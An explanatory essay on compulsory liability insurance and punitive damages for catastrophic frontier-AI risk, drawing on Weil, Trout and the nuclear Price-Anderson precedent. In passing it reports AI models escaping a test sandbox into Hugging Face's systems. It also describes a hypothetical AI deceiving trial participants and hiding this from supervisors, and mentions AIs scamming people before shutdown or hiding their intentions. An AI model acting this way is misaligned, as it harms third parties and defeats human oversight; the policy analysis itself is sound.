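# Compulsory liability insurance for catastrophic risks from frontier AI

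## Why might the threat of lawsuits fail to prevent an AI catastrophe?

Compulsory liability insurance is a legal duty to hold cover for the harm one may do to other people. Massachusetts was the first US state to require it of drivers, in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), a market survey by the Washington think tank CSIS. Operators of nuclear power plants must carry it too. Several legal scholars and the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio want governments to require it of frontier developers, the companies that train AI systems at or near the limit of current capability. They are concerned with disasters much larger than a car crash, such as a terrorist building a biological weapon with a model's help, a financial collapse, or a system that escapes its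 makers' control and wrecks computer networks around the world.

Victims of an AI catastrophe could already sue. The argument for compulsory insurance begins with reasons the fear of a lawsuit may not make a developer careful enough.

### How liability is meant to deter

Suppose a company's product has a 1-in-100 chance of causing $500 million of damage to third parties, meaning people outside the bargain between the company and its customers. If the company would have to pay, its expected loss is $5 million. A safeguard that halves the chance is then worth $2.5 million to it, and a sensible company will buy the safeguard at any lower price. In the ideal case, as Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, sets it out, well-informed companies facing working courts keep adding precautions until the next one would cost more than the harm it averts. (Trout has since joined the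 Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which sells insurance against AI risks.)

Third parties depend on the threat of lawsuits because they have no contract to fall back on. In July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its models, while being tested for hacking skill in a sealed environment, had escaped and broken into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company. Hugging Face, which had no contract with OpenAI, asked for a full log of the models' actions and $100 million of computing power to spend on community defenses. When CSIS described the incident, OpenAI had agreed to neither.

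Under negligence, a victim must prove that the person who harmed them failed to take reasonable care, for example by reading a text message while driving. A driver who hits a cyclist because well-maintained brakes failed without warning is not liable. Under strict liability, the victim doesn't have to prove a lack of care, so the owner of a tiger that bites someone is liable however secure the cage was. Compensatory damages cover the victim's actual loss, such as the hospital bill and lost wages of a diner poisoned by a restaurant. A court may add punitive damages to punish or deter, for example if the restaurant's owner knew the meat had spoiled and served it anyway.

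### Where deterrence stops

The threat of lawsuits can fully deter a company only if the company can pay for the harm it might cause. If a company that could pay at most $100 billion has a 1-in-1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in harm, society's expected loss is $1 billion, but the company's is only $100 million. In general, if an accident has probability *p* and causes harm *H*, society expects to lose *p* times *H*, while a company that can pay at most *A* expects to pay *p* times the smaller of *H* and *A*. Lawyers call a company judgment-proof when it cannot pay the damages it could owe, and the part it could never pay does not deter it.

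The effect on precautions is worse than the tenfold gap suggests. A safeguard that halves the chance of the accident saves society $500 million in expected losses and the company $50 million, so the company won't spend $60 million on it. A safeguard that halves the *size* of the accident, from $1 trillion to $500 billion, also saves society $500 million, but it saves the company nothing, since either accident would bankrupt it. Emergency shutdown procedures and limits on how widely a model can spread are safeguards of this second kind.

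Larger awards don't help, because the company has only $100 billion to pay with, even if a court adds punitive damages to the trillion. Gabriel Weil, a legal scholar, therefore proposes attaching punitive damages to smaller accidents that a developer can still pay for. Negligence deters somewhat better than strict liability, because a company that meets the standard of care owes nothing. If reasonable care would halve the risk in the example, taking it would save the company its whole expected payment of $100 million under negligence, but only $50 million under strict liability. However, the court has to be able to tell what reasonable care was, and the AI industry has no settled standard. CSIS notes that claimants in Britain, who mostly have to prove negligence, face this difficulty.

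Insurance could cover some accidents that cost more than the developer's assets, but only up to a limit. Trout puts that limit at about $20 billion for one company, the most that firms such as airlines and nuclear operators might assemble by stacking several commercial policies. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 cost roughly $10 billion worldwide, according to *Healthy Insurance Markets Will Be Critical for AI Governance* (Trout, 2026). A start-up with $2 billion could pay for damage on that scale only if it also had a large insurance policy.

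Other accidents would cause losses greater than all insurers together could cover. The same article puts the cost of the coronavirus pandemic to the United States alone at about $16 trillion. American property and casualty insurers have a combined surplus (capital beyond their expected obligations) of around $1.1 trillion, which also backs all their home and car policies.

A catastrophe might also end or disable the legal system. Nobody could then sue or collect, so a developer can expect to pay nothing for such a catastrophe, however rich it is and whatever insurance it holds. These harms, together with those that no insurance could cover, are the uninsurable risks, and they are what worries many of the people who propose these schemes. Trout argues that precautions against lesser catastrophes also reduce the risk of extinction, as far as the two risks are correlated. That seems plausible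 for a safeguard such as containment during testing. But the correlation is an assumption, and a developer could become very good at preventing ordinary disasters without addressing the mechanism behind the worst one.

### Could today's developers pay?

Trout assessed whether individual AI companies would be judgment-proof against a $20 billion liability. Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Amazon would not be, since each had net assets in the hundreds of billions. Smaller companies such as Mistral and Cohere plausibly would be. OpenAI and Anthropic were uncertain cases because neither was likely to have the cash at hand, so their ability to pay depended on whether investors would put in more money after a disaster.

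Those figures date from 2025, when Trout cited a valuation of about $60 billion for Anthropic. In *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (November 2026), the Associated Press reported that the company was valued at roughly $1.75 trillion after its first day of trading. Mowshowitz (2026) estimates in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that it had about $131 billion on hand before the share sale. A $20 billion judgment would hurt Anthropic but not bankrupt it.

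A $1 trillion judgment could exceed what an AI company can pay, however high its share price was the day before the disaster. A company's market value is what investors will pay for a claim on its future profits, not money the company holds. Shareholders have limited liability, so a court cannot make them pay victims from their own wealth. The company could raise cash by selling new shares, but by then buyers would know about the disaster, the lawsuits, the loss of customers and the scrutiny from regulators. Much of what an AI company owns would also be hard to sell. Trout points out that the start-ups' assets are mostly intangible (algorithms, a brand, know-how) or consist of skilled staff, who can leave, and California law does not enforce agreements that would stop them from joining a competitor.

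People injured in an AI catastrophe would compete with the developer's other creditors for its money. Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases total about $895.4 billion, nearly all for computing, according to the amended prospectus (reported in Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The payments are spread over many years and cover the equipment that earns the company its revenue, so they don't indicate insolvency. In a bankruptcy, however, suppliers with broken contracts would have the same priority as the injured, and lenders holding collateral would rank ahead of both.

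The risk of losing their shares' value still gives owners a reason to prevent a disaster. If one destroyed a company worth $1.75 trillion, its owners would lose $1.75 trillion. At odds of 1 in 1,000, that is an expected loss of $1.75 billion, more than society expects to lose in the example above. Trout criticizes the simple model of the judgment-proof company for leaving this out, since it counts present assets and ignores future profits. But the owners' loss is also capped, at far less than the cost of a $16 trillion pandemic, and a company that is falling behind has much less to lose. Being first to market also brings more of those future profits, which gives companies a reason to be less cautious.

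Trout came to think that inability to pay is not the main distortion in the industry, which surprised him because he and Weil had both earlier treated it as the main one. He gives more weight to the race for market share, safety research that competitors can copy for free, and overconfident founders. He asks whether Sam Altman or Elon Musk would behave much differently if their companies had to keep $20 billion, or even $80 billion, in cash in case of an accident, and he suspects they would not. He may well be right about $20 billion, but he chose that figure because it is the most that insurers could cover, so his test measures how much insurance could fix rather than how far developers are under-deterred. No frontier developer could pay for a harm of $1 trillion.

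### What insurers will cover now

Anthropic told prospective shareholders much the same in the prospectus it filed in October 2026. It warned that a single insurer, or even the whole insurance industry, may lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophic incident, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026). *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (Zeballos-Roig, 2026) quotes the filing as saying that the company's existing policies "may not provide sufficient coverage". *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the company also acknowledged that the technology could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity".

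Companies selling shares must disclose potential risks, and their lawyers tend to list everything. *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports that Anthropic's list ran to 93 pages. The warning is therefore poor evidence that a catastrophe is likely, but it is better evidence about insurance, because Anthropic knows what its policies say and what insurers have offered to sell it.

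The known amounts of insurance cover are small. In 2024, Weil assumed that the liability insurance market could cover at most about $10 billion. CSIS finds that the largest known cover for frontier developers is now in the low hundreds of millions of dollars. The best-known figure is OpenAI's cover of up to $300 million for emerging AI risks, reported by the *Financial Times* in October 2025, though Semafor noted that accounts of the amount conflicted. Cover of $300 million would pay for 0.03 percent of a trillion-dollar harm. Specialist insurers such as Armilla and the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company write policies of up to $25 million and $50 million per customer, respectively. Claims have already exceeded cover of this size. *Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Anthropic's insurance did not fully pay for its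 $1.5 billion copyright settlement with authors.

Insurers are holding back mainly because they cannot see inside a developer's systems well enough to set a price, and because they fear many losses at once. Home insurance works because most houses do not burn in the same week, so everyone's premiums can cover the few that do. But thousands of unrelated businesses may rely on one AI model, and a single defect could harm all of them at once. Kevin Kalinich of the insurance broker Aon has said that insurers cannot afford one mistake by an AI provider that turns into 1,000 or 10,000 losses. Size is a constraint even where the risk is easy to understand. S&P Global expects insurers to lack the capacity to provide even ordinary property insurance for the full value of the largest data centers, which are worth $20 billion to $30 billion per site.

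Meanwhile, insurers are removing AI coverage from the policies that businesses already hold. CSIS reports that the Insurance Services Office, which drafts standard wording for American insurers, introduced an exclusion for generative AI in general liability policies on January 1, 2026, and that by April state regulators had approved more than 80 percent of insurers' requests to exclude AI-related damage. It adds that more than 60 insurers filed for exclusions during the year, and that in July the Office confirmed it was drafting another for AI agents, which are systems that act on their own. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed wording that would bar any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Insurers don't have to use the exclusions once they are approved, and AIG, which has approval, says it has no current plans to do so. Many older policies therefore still cover AI accidents without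 mentioning them.

Existing insurance policies are unlikely to cover an AI catastrophe. Trout finds that they almost certainly exclude war-like acts, nuclear and radiological harm, and the failure of critical infrastructure, and that they limit what the insurer pays for any single event. An AI-assisted attack on a power grid could fall under two of those exclusions.

### The basic case for compulsion

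A developer that cannot pay for a disaster has little reason to buy this cover voluntarily. For example, suppose a developer has $2 billion and a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $20 billion in harm. Uninsured, it expects to pay $2 million a year. Full cover would cost at least $20 million a year, and most of the benefit would go to victims it could not have compensated itself. A law that makes this cover a condition of doing business gives victims an insurer to collect from.

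Compulsory insurance also changes what the developer gains from being careful. If the insurer can observe the improvement and prices it in, halving the risk cuts the premium by $10 million a year, compared with the $1 million a year it saved the developer without insurance. With $20 billion at stake, the insurer would have strong reason to test the models, demand safeguards and refuse reckless applicants before an accident happens. Trout adds that even crude premiums, based only on a company's size and how widely it deploys its systems, turn a distant loss into a cost in this year's budget. But insurance also creates moral hazard, the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. Whether insurers' scrutiny outweighs it is disputed, in nuclear power as elsewhere.

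The richest developers could pay $20 billion themselves, so for them insurance matters more for the insurer's outside examination of the risk than for the money. OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly explored captives, subsidiaries that a company funds to insure itself, and Google and Microsoft already use them. If a developer satisfied the law with a captive, victims could collect no more than they could without it, and nobody outside the company would have examined the risk.

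## How would Weil's punitive damages and required insurance work?

A developer may be unable to pay for a catastrophe after it happens. *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (Weil, 2024) therefore proposed making developers pay earlier, when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been much worse. Victims of the smaller harm would sue under strict liability, and the court would add punitive damages for the catastrophe the developer had risked. Developers would also have to carry liability insurance, so an insurer would have to accept the risk before they trained or released a dangerous model.

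### Strict liability for dangerous models

Weil thinks victims suing for negligence will often be unable to name a precaution the developer should have taken, because nobody yet knows how to make a highly capable system reliably safe. Courts also tend to examine how carefully someone did something rather than whether they should have done it. In the AXRP podcast interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, he gives the example of a driver who hits a pedestrian with an SUV. The court will ask whether the driver was speeding or texting, but not whether someone traveling alone needed such a heavy car. He expects courts to be just as unwilling to ask whether a developer should have built a model.

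American courts already apply strict liability to "abnormally dangerous" activities, which are uncommon and pose a serious risk even when everyone involved takes reasonable care. In *Your AI Breaks It You Buy It*, an essay in Noema, Weil compares frontier AI to blasting with dynamite and keeping wild animals. He thinks adding AI to the list would be a modest step, but that courts are unlikely to take it unprompted. Van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* that courts rarely expand the list and usually don't apply it to manufacturers once a dangerous object has left their control. A legislature could settle the matter. A model bill from the Future of Life Institute (2026), a nonprofit that campaigns on risks from AI, would make frontier developers strictly liable and void any contract that forces someone else to cover their costs.

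Ramakrishnan (2026), in *Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence*, replies that Weil underrates negligence. Courts have held that a drug company breaches its duty of care by selling a drug too harmful for anyone to use, and he sees no reason why they couldn't hold the same for a model. He also argues that negligence deters better when a company might go bankrupt. In his example, a developer with less than $1 trillion can release a model with a 1 percent chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, or release it in a more profitable way with a 1 percent chance of causing $5 trillion. Paying for either disaster would bankrupt the developer, so only negligence, which might excuse it for taking care, gives it a reason to choose the safer release.

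That is a good argument against strict liability alone. Weil's punitive damages are meant to supply the missing incentive. The two releases carry expected harms of $10 billion and $50 billion, so a warning shot would cost the developer more after the second. His case for strict liability therefore depends heavily on the punitive damages working.

### Charging for a catastrophe that did not happen

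Weil's main example is an AI system that runs a clinical trial for a risky new drug. It has trouble recruiting participants honestly, so it deceives or coerces them and hides this from its human supervisors. The drug injures the participants, and they sue. The developer presumably thought the system was safe, and was lucky that its dishonesty came to light in a drug trial instead of something more ambitious.

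*Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance* (Weil, 2024) gives an example in which 100 participants each suffer $100,000 of harm, so compensatory damages come to $10 million. Suppose the jury also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2 percent chance of an uninsurable catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is $2 billion, so each of the 100 participants would receive another $20 million in punitive damages.

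Not every injury is equally good evidence of a catastrophic risk, so Weil, in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*, gives a formula for dividing the money:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

- S is the punitive damages that one plaintiff receives.
- N is the total uninsurable harm to be expected from the defendant's conduct, judged by what the defendant knew or should have known when it trained or deployed the system.
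- CP is the plaintiff's own compensatory damages.
- CT is the total compensable harm from the defendant's conduct, so CP/CT is the plaintiff's share of it.
- EP is the elasticity of the uninsurable risk with respect to the plaintiff's injury, meaning how far precautions against that injury would also reduce the risk of catastrophe.
- EA is the average elasticity across all the compensable harms.

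If precautions that halve the expected injury also halve the catastrophic risk, the elasticity is 1. If they cut the catastrophic risk by only 10 percent, it is 0.2. In the clinical trial, making the system honest would protect the participants and also make it less likely to deceive people in pursuit of something worse, so the elasticity is high. Suppose another participant was hurt because the system misread a decimal point in a dosage table. Fixing that error would do little to prevent deception, so this participant would receive a smaller share of the punitive damages.

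For example, suppose deploying a system creates a one-in-a-million risk of human extinction. US regulators value a life at around $10 million, so the deaths of 8 billion people would cost $80,000 trillion, ignoring future generations. N is a millionth of that, or $80 billion. A plaintiff who suffered 10 percent of the compensable harm, with an elasticity 1.5 times the average, would receive $80 billion × 0.1 × 1.5, or $12 billion. If the average elasticity is weighted by injury size, the other plaintiffs would share the remaining $68 billion.

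The result also depends on where uninsurable harm begins. Weil told AXRP that his paper set the threshold at $1 trillion, although he understood that the largest actual policies cover around $10 billion. At that threshold, a $500 billion accident would be too small to count toward N, even though a developer with $100 billion could pay only a fifth of the compensation. Weil now suggests starting with a low threshold and raising it for any company that proves it can buy more coverage.

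### How likely is a warning shot?

Weil wants developers to expect to pay for about as much harm as they expect to cause. Whether his formula achieves this depends on CT, which he describes in two ways. He defines it as the compensable harm *expected* from the defendant's conduct, but then says to estimate it by adding up the harm the system has actually done.

Suppose the extinction risk is again $80 billion, and there is a 10 percent chance of a warning shot that does $1 billion of harm. If CT is the harm actually done, it equals $1 billion, and the punitive damages total $80 billion. But the developer has only a 10 percent chance of paying them, so its expected payment is $8 billion. If CT is the harm expected beforehand, it equals $100 million. The victims' losses are then ten times CT, so the punitive damages total $800 billion. The expected payment is then the full $80 billion, but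 only if the developer can pay $800 billion, which no insurer could cover.

Weil's clinical-trial figures match the harm actually done, because he divides exactly $2 billion among the participants without adjusting for the chance that nobody would have been hurt. This adjustment makes little difference if a warning shot is very likely. If the probability is 90 percent, an $80 billion award has an expected payment of $72 billion, and raising the award to $89 billion would bring the expected payment to about $80 billion.

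Weil accepts that his scheme needs a high probability of at least one warning shot before the catastrophe. He adds that none has to occur, as long as companies expect them and take care to avoid them. But a company's expected payment can't exceed the probability of a warning shot times the most the company could pay. For a developer with $100 billion and a 10 percent chance of a warning shot, that limit is $10 billion, whatever N is.

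This makes the scheme weakest for the most dangerous systems. At a 1-in-1,000 risk of extinction, N is $80 trillion. Cutting the risk to 1 in 10,000 would reduce N to $8 trillion, but either award would bankrupt the developer, so the punitive damages give it no reason to reduce the risk. Weil acknowledged to AXRP that the award would be uncollectable for a system with, say, a 50 percent chance of causing an existential catastrophe, but the problem begins at much smaller risks.

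A developer might also learn to prevent warning shots without preventing catastrophes. Weil's formula guards against this to some extent, because a fix that reduces small harms but leaves N unchanged doesn't reduce the total punitive damages unless it eliminates the small harms entirely, in which case nobody sues and the developer pays nothing. If CT is the harm actually done, even a partial fix lowers the developer's expected payment. Cutting the chance of a warning shot from 10 percent to 1 percent would lower that payment from $8 billion to $800 million without changing the extinction risk.

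Weil concedes that warning shots might be rare and that precautions might address only the small harms, but he sees no strong reason to think either is likely. He suggests that even if a dangerous system gave no warning, a slightly different version of it probably would. The escape of OpenAI's models into Hugging Face's systems is some evidence for his view. Weil (2026) notes in *Don’t Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* that the escape involved weakened safeguards and a breach of containment, failures that could also lead to a catastrophe. However, a more capable system might hide its intentions until it could do much more damage, and accidents involving less capable systems can't rule that out.

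### Why an insurer has to agree

The required insurance would increase with a model's dangerous capabilities. Before training, the amount would depend on the capabilities the developer anticipated, and before deployment, on those measured in tests. Weil suggests that a regulator could estimate the worst harm a model might cause and set the minimum cover accordingly. A developer that could not find an affordable policy would have to persuade its investors to put up the capital instead, or not deploy the model.

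Liability restrains only people who believe they might have to pay. Weil's example is Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who did not take extinction risk seriously and so wouldn't have worried about having to pay for it. Van der Merwe and colleagues describe the same problem as a winner's curse, in which the companies most eager to deploy are those that most underestimate the danger. Weil expects insurers to be more cautious because they lose money if they underestimate the danger. Insurers would also restrain a developer that wrongly expected no warning shots.

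But if warning shots are rare, an insurer would be right to expect few claims and charge low premiums. The insurer can correct a developer's mistakes about how much a court will order the developer to pay, but it has no reason of its own to care about harms for which no court will ever award damages.

In his 2026 article, Weil accepts that extreme risks are unlikely to affect the premium, because the insurer couldn't pay for them either. He now aims the insurance requirement at the "insurable layer" of harms, which private capital can cover. For risks beyond it, he would keep the punitive damages, make insurers disclose their risk assessments, and hold them liable for false ones. Weil and Arnold (2025), in *Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, also warn that insurance without underlying liability probably won't make companies bear the cost of their risks.

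Punitive damages would raise the premium only if the policy covered them. Some states forbid insurers from paying punitive damages because doing so shifts the punishment away from the wrongdoer. In those states, the premium would reflect only ordinary compensation, and the developer would again be the only party with a reason to consider the catastrophe. Legislators could lift the ban for AI, but Weil understands that policies top out at roughly $10 billion, which is an eighth of an $80 billion award.

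### Could courts do this?

In *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI*, Trout (2024) objects that Weil's scheme has no legal precedent, that harms correlated with catastrophe might be hard to find, that courts' estimates would be erratic, and that the signal to developers would be too noisy to act on.

Weil largely agrees about the law. Courts award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which is harder to prove than ordinary negligence. The Constitution's due process clause also limits how far punitive damages may exceed compensation, and in the clinical trial they are 200 times the compensation. Courts have sometimes added damages for harms that a defendant caused but few victims sued over, but never for harm that the defendant risked and did not cause.

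In almost every state, survivors can sue for what they lost when someone died, but nobody can sue for what life was worth to the person who died. A court that followed this rule literally would value a quick and painless extinction at zero, since there would be no survivors. Weil doubts that a court that had accepted the rest of his argument would go that far, but he wants legislatures to change the rule.

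Weil thinks state courts could make most of these changes but probably won't. The economists A. Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell argued decades ago that punitive damages should make up for the chance that a wrongdoer escapes being sued, and courts did not adopt their approach. Legislation is a better route, partly because a statute would give companies fair notice, which might satisfy due process. Still, Weil admits that when legislatures change liability law, they almost always make suing harder. Recklessness might be less of an obstacle than he fears. Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would invite punitive damages by arguing in its defense that it released a dangerous model because it had no way to reduce the danger. Even then, existing law would not set the award equal to N.

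Weil's examples of correlated harms are the clinical trial and failed attempts to seize power, such as a system that scams people online to gather resources before someone shuts it down. To estimate N, he suggests that specialists list the ways a model could cause a catastrophe, then estimate for each one the probability that the model is capable of it and the probability that a capable model would do it. If those probabilities are 1 percent and 0.1 percent, and the catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, that scenario adds $10 million to N. The total is a minimum because the list will be incomplete.

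Experts disagree greatly about such probabilities. Weil answers that every policy on AI risk depends on some estimate of that risk, and that a jury makes its estimate after an accident has revealed something about the system. Using what the accident revealed is in tension with his rule that N must reflect what the developer could have known beforehand. He reconciles the two by treating the accident as evidence of what the developer should have known, but he warns jurors not to read too much into it.

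He also argues that juries don't have to be accurate, because if their errors cancel out on average, a developer deciding whether to release a model will still expect to pay the right amount. But this holds only if the developer can pay the high awards. Suppose the right award is $80 billion, and juries are equally likely to award $20 billion or $140 billion. The average award is correct, but a developer with $100 billion would pay either $20 billion or $100 billion, for an average of $60 billion. Disagreement about very small probabilities makes the problem worse. If nine juries put the risk of extinction at one in a million and a tenth puts it at one in a thousand, their average is about one in 10,000, a hundred times the estimate of the first nine.

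Trout worries that a developer facing such unpredictable awards might think its money is more safely spent on lawyers than on safety research, and would rather have the government charge a fee in advance. Weil's best reply is the insurance requirement, because a premium is a known cost that the developer pays before anyone is hurt. That helps with harms insurers can cover, but by his own account the premium would reflect little of the risk of the catastrophes that the punitive damages are for.

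### Regulation first?

Van der Merwe and colleagues would choose regulation over lawsuits if they had to pick. Victims may be unable to trace a harm to a particular model, and a final judgment can take years or decades. Courts also sometimes limit liability for very large disasters because they consider the sums unfair. Harms such as election interference may leave no injured person with a claim. Van der Merwe and colleagues still want liability to fill the gap until meaningful regulation exists and to reinforce it afterwards.

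Weil replies that regulators know less about frontier AI than the companies they would regulate. He argues that regulators can enforce existing safety practices but are badly placed to make companies discover new ones. A developer that has to pay for its risks, however, profits from any discovery that reduces them. Legislation could announce the liability rules in advance, so nobody would have to wait for the first judgment to learn them. He accepts that direct regulation may be needed for open-weight models, whose effects on other developers courts could not trace, and for security against foreign governments' hackers.

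Weil's point about discovery is persuasive. But regulation is most useful where his scheme is weakest, because a rule that requires secure containment binds even a company that could never pay for a disaster, and it doesn't depend on a warning shot.

Ramakrishnan adds that the threat of lawsuits discourages developers from looking for dangers, because what they find may help a plaintiff. Weil's formula could discourage them further, since a developer's own test results would be evidence about N. But Weil expects insurers to charge more for models they can't evaluate, which would reward openness. If the largest developers insure themselves, they wouldn't have that incentive to be open.

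Strict liability could also cost victims more than they gain from it. Geistfeld (2026), in *Insurability and Liability for AI-Caused Harms*, observes that many injured people already have their own cover, such as health insurance. If the developer's insurer must pay for the same injuries, the public pays twice, through its own premiums and through higher prices for AI products. If strict liability prevented $10 million of injuries a year but added $15 million to the cost of insurance, the people it was meant to protect would be worse off. The objection is strongest for ordinary injuries and much weaker for a disaster that would overwhelm the victims' own insurers. A statute that applied strict liability only to severe harms would avoid most of the duplication, but it could also exclude the smaller accidents that Weil wants to use as warning shots.

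## Would compulsory insurance make developers safer, as it is said to have done in nuclear power?

Nuclear power is the main precedent for making an industry insure against its own catastrophes. At first, American utilities largely refused to build reactors because they could not buy affordable accident insurance. Congress responded with the Price-Anderson Act of 1957. According to *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report for the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, Congress wanted to ensure there was money for victims and to remove a barrier to private investment. The proposals for AI rely on the further claim that the insurance made the plants safer.

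### How the nuclear scheme works

Operators of American nuclear plants must buy $500 million of private liability insurance for each site. The only seller is American Nuclear Insurers (ANI), a pool of ordinary insurance companies that share the risk. The average annual premium for a site with one reactor is about $1.1 million, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief* (July 2025).

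If an accident causes more than $500 million of damage, every reactor owner in the country pays toward the excess, up to about $158 million per reactor. These payments are called retrospective premiums because they are due only after an accident. The Congressional Research Service (2025) notes that owners pay the same amount for each large reactor. If an accident cost $8 billion, ANI would pay the first $500 million and the owners of the 95 reactors in the pool would pay about $79 million per reactor, however well they had run them. This second layer would raise at most about $15 billion. A possible 5 percent surcharge would bring the total from all sources to a little over $16 billion.

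The Act directs claims to the operator, so victims don't have to work out whether the operator, the manufacturer or a supplier was to blame. It also caps liability at the maximum insurance available to the industry (Congressional Research Service, 2018). If damages exceed the cap, victims depend on Congress, which has committed only to consider whether they need more help.

In 1979, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. Insurers had $140 million available. They advanced living expenses to families who had evacuated, reimbursed more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, and later settled a class action over economic losses. According to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, they had paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs by the time litigation ended in 2003. That was about half the money available, so the accident did not test whether other operators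 would pay their share of the costs of a larger accident.

### Trout's version for AI

*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have. A law might define them by the size of the loss, the kind of technical failure, the type of threat (such as a biological weapon) or what was damaged (such as a power grid). Developers would face strict, exclusive and capped liability for the harm, and would have to insure against it.

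Trout favors strict liability because developers are usually best placed to prevent these accidents, especially as their systems come to act with less human direction. Strict liability also leaves less to argue about in court. Exclusive liability, under which victims can sue only the developer, reduces the capital insurers must set aside. If victims could also sue the model's cloud host and the business using it, all three would need policies, and insurers would have to set aside capital for each. But under exclusive liability, a business that used the model recklessly would owe the victims nothing.

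Insurance would be compulsory partly because, as Weil argues, developers cannot pay for the worst accidents and may underestimate the danger. Trout adds that the riskiest developers would be the most eager to buy voluntary insurance, which would raise the price for everyone.

Trout supports the cap because premiums for unlimited cover would be prohibitive, and because a cap set well above a company's assets and backed by insurance would still make the company pay for more than it does now. He also thinks raising the cap far above, say, $200 billion would make developers do less without making them much more careful.

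That last argument is weak because Trout offers no evidence for the figure, and because doing less could be the best precaution if it means not releasing a dangerous model. Trout himself says in his 2025 article that competition has plausibly led developers to deploy their products sooner and more widely than is good for society. A cap also has the same defect as bankruptcy, because shrinking a $1 trillion accident to $300 billion would save the developer and its insurer nothing.

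Weil's punitive damages, by contrast, are meant to make developers pay for the whole risk. For a 1-in-1,000 chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, they would aim for an expected payment of $1 billion, whereas a $200 billion cap would reduce it to $200 million. Trout accepts the smaller payment to keep the risk insurable, and leaves losses above the cap to the government. But he later estimated that commercial insurers could assemble only a tenth of the $200 billion for one company.

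### Did insurance make reactors safer?

ANI employs nuclear engineers, inspects plants and can add a surcharge based on what the inspectors find. Trout reports that ANI's ratings correlate with the federal regulator's reports. He also cites a 1981 study that inferred from premiums that insurers expected a serious accident about once in every 400 years of reactor operation. The latest government-commissioned report at the time estimated once in 20,000 years. A 1992 review of actual accidents found that the insurers had been closer. However, insurers charge extra when they are unsure, so their premiums may have been accurate partly by luck.

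The most impressive safety work came from the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO), which the industry set up after Three Mile Island. INPO inspects plants, grades them and spreads good practice. Operators must join it to buy a policy from Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited (NEIL), a mutual insurer owned by the companies it insures, and INPO's inspections affect what operators pay. INPO once got a utility's chief executive and chief operating officer fired by sharing its unheeded warnings with the utility's board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. Critical safety incidents at American plants have fallen more than tenfold, and Trout gives insurers much of the credit.

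Nobody can say how much credit insurers deserve for making nuclear plants safer. Throughout this period, a federal regulator also licensed and inspected the plants and could revoke a license. Operators feared INPO's warnings partly because the regulator might act on them. They also feared that one more accident would turn the public against all of them. Every plant faced these pressures and every plant was insured, so there are no uninsured plants to compare them with.

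Three Mile Island had ANI's insurance before its accident. Trout concedes that skeptics have a point, and suggests that mutuals such as NEIL work better than insurers with outside shareholders. But NEIL and INPO began just as the accident brought a regulatory backlash, so comparing safety before and after cannot separate their effects from those of the backlash. The timing does count against relying on retrospective premiums alone, because Congress added them in 1975 and the operators built no effective system for policing one another until the accident four years later.

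Another problem with using NEIL as a precedent is that the cover it is best known for pays to stabilize and clean up the operator's own site, while ANI covers claims from the public. The regulator requires at least $1.06 billion of the site cover. A meltdown ruins the plant as well as threatening the neighbors, so operators who protect their own property also protect other people. This overlap would be missing if an AI model helped a terrorist build a biological weapon, because the attack would leave the developer's data centers intact.

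Pressure from other companies can also keep problems hidden. When the owner of Three Mile Island sued the reactor's manufacturer, damaging information about both companies began to emerge. Owners of other nuclear plants pressed for a settlement to prevent further embarrassment, and the two companies settled.

### Does the comparison work at AI's scale?

If six frontier developers had to fund a $200 billion pool after a disaster, the way reactor owners would have to fund theirs, each would owe about $33 billion. That is 210 times the maximum retrospective premium for one reactor, which is $158 million. A company with 20 reactors would owe about $3.2 billion. If the developer that caused the disaster went bankrupt, the other five would owe $40 billion each. In the nuclear pool, one missing premium would cost owners less than $2 million for each remaining reactor.

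Insurers would also find AI harder to learn about than nuclear power. American power reactors come in two basic types and run for decades, so insurers can often learn something about other plants from a fault at one. AI developers replace their models within months, and a new model may be able to do things no earlier one could. Trout answers that data on AI is easier to get in one respect, because insurers can cheaply attack a live model to see how it fails, which nobody can do to a reactor. Such tests help find the failures that testers think to look for, but they are less useful for predicting what happens when millions of people use the model.

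A reactor accident also starts in one known place, whereas a defect in an AI model can cause losses wherever the model runs, and some victims might never learn the cause. In these respects AI is more like computer security, where insurance has a much less encouraging record.

### What cyber insurers failed to do

Cyber insurance covers losses such as those from data theft and ransomware. In October 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security held a meeting of experts on how to expand the market. Officials hoped that insurers would learn from claims which defenses worked, then offer discounts to companies that used them. The market grew, but Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *Why Liability and Insurance Won’t Save AI*, argue that cyber insurance did little to improve computer security.

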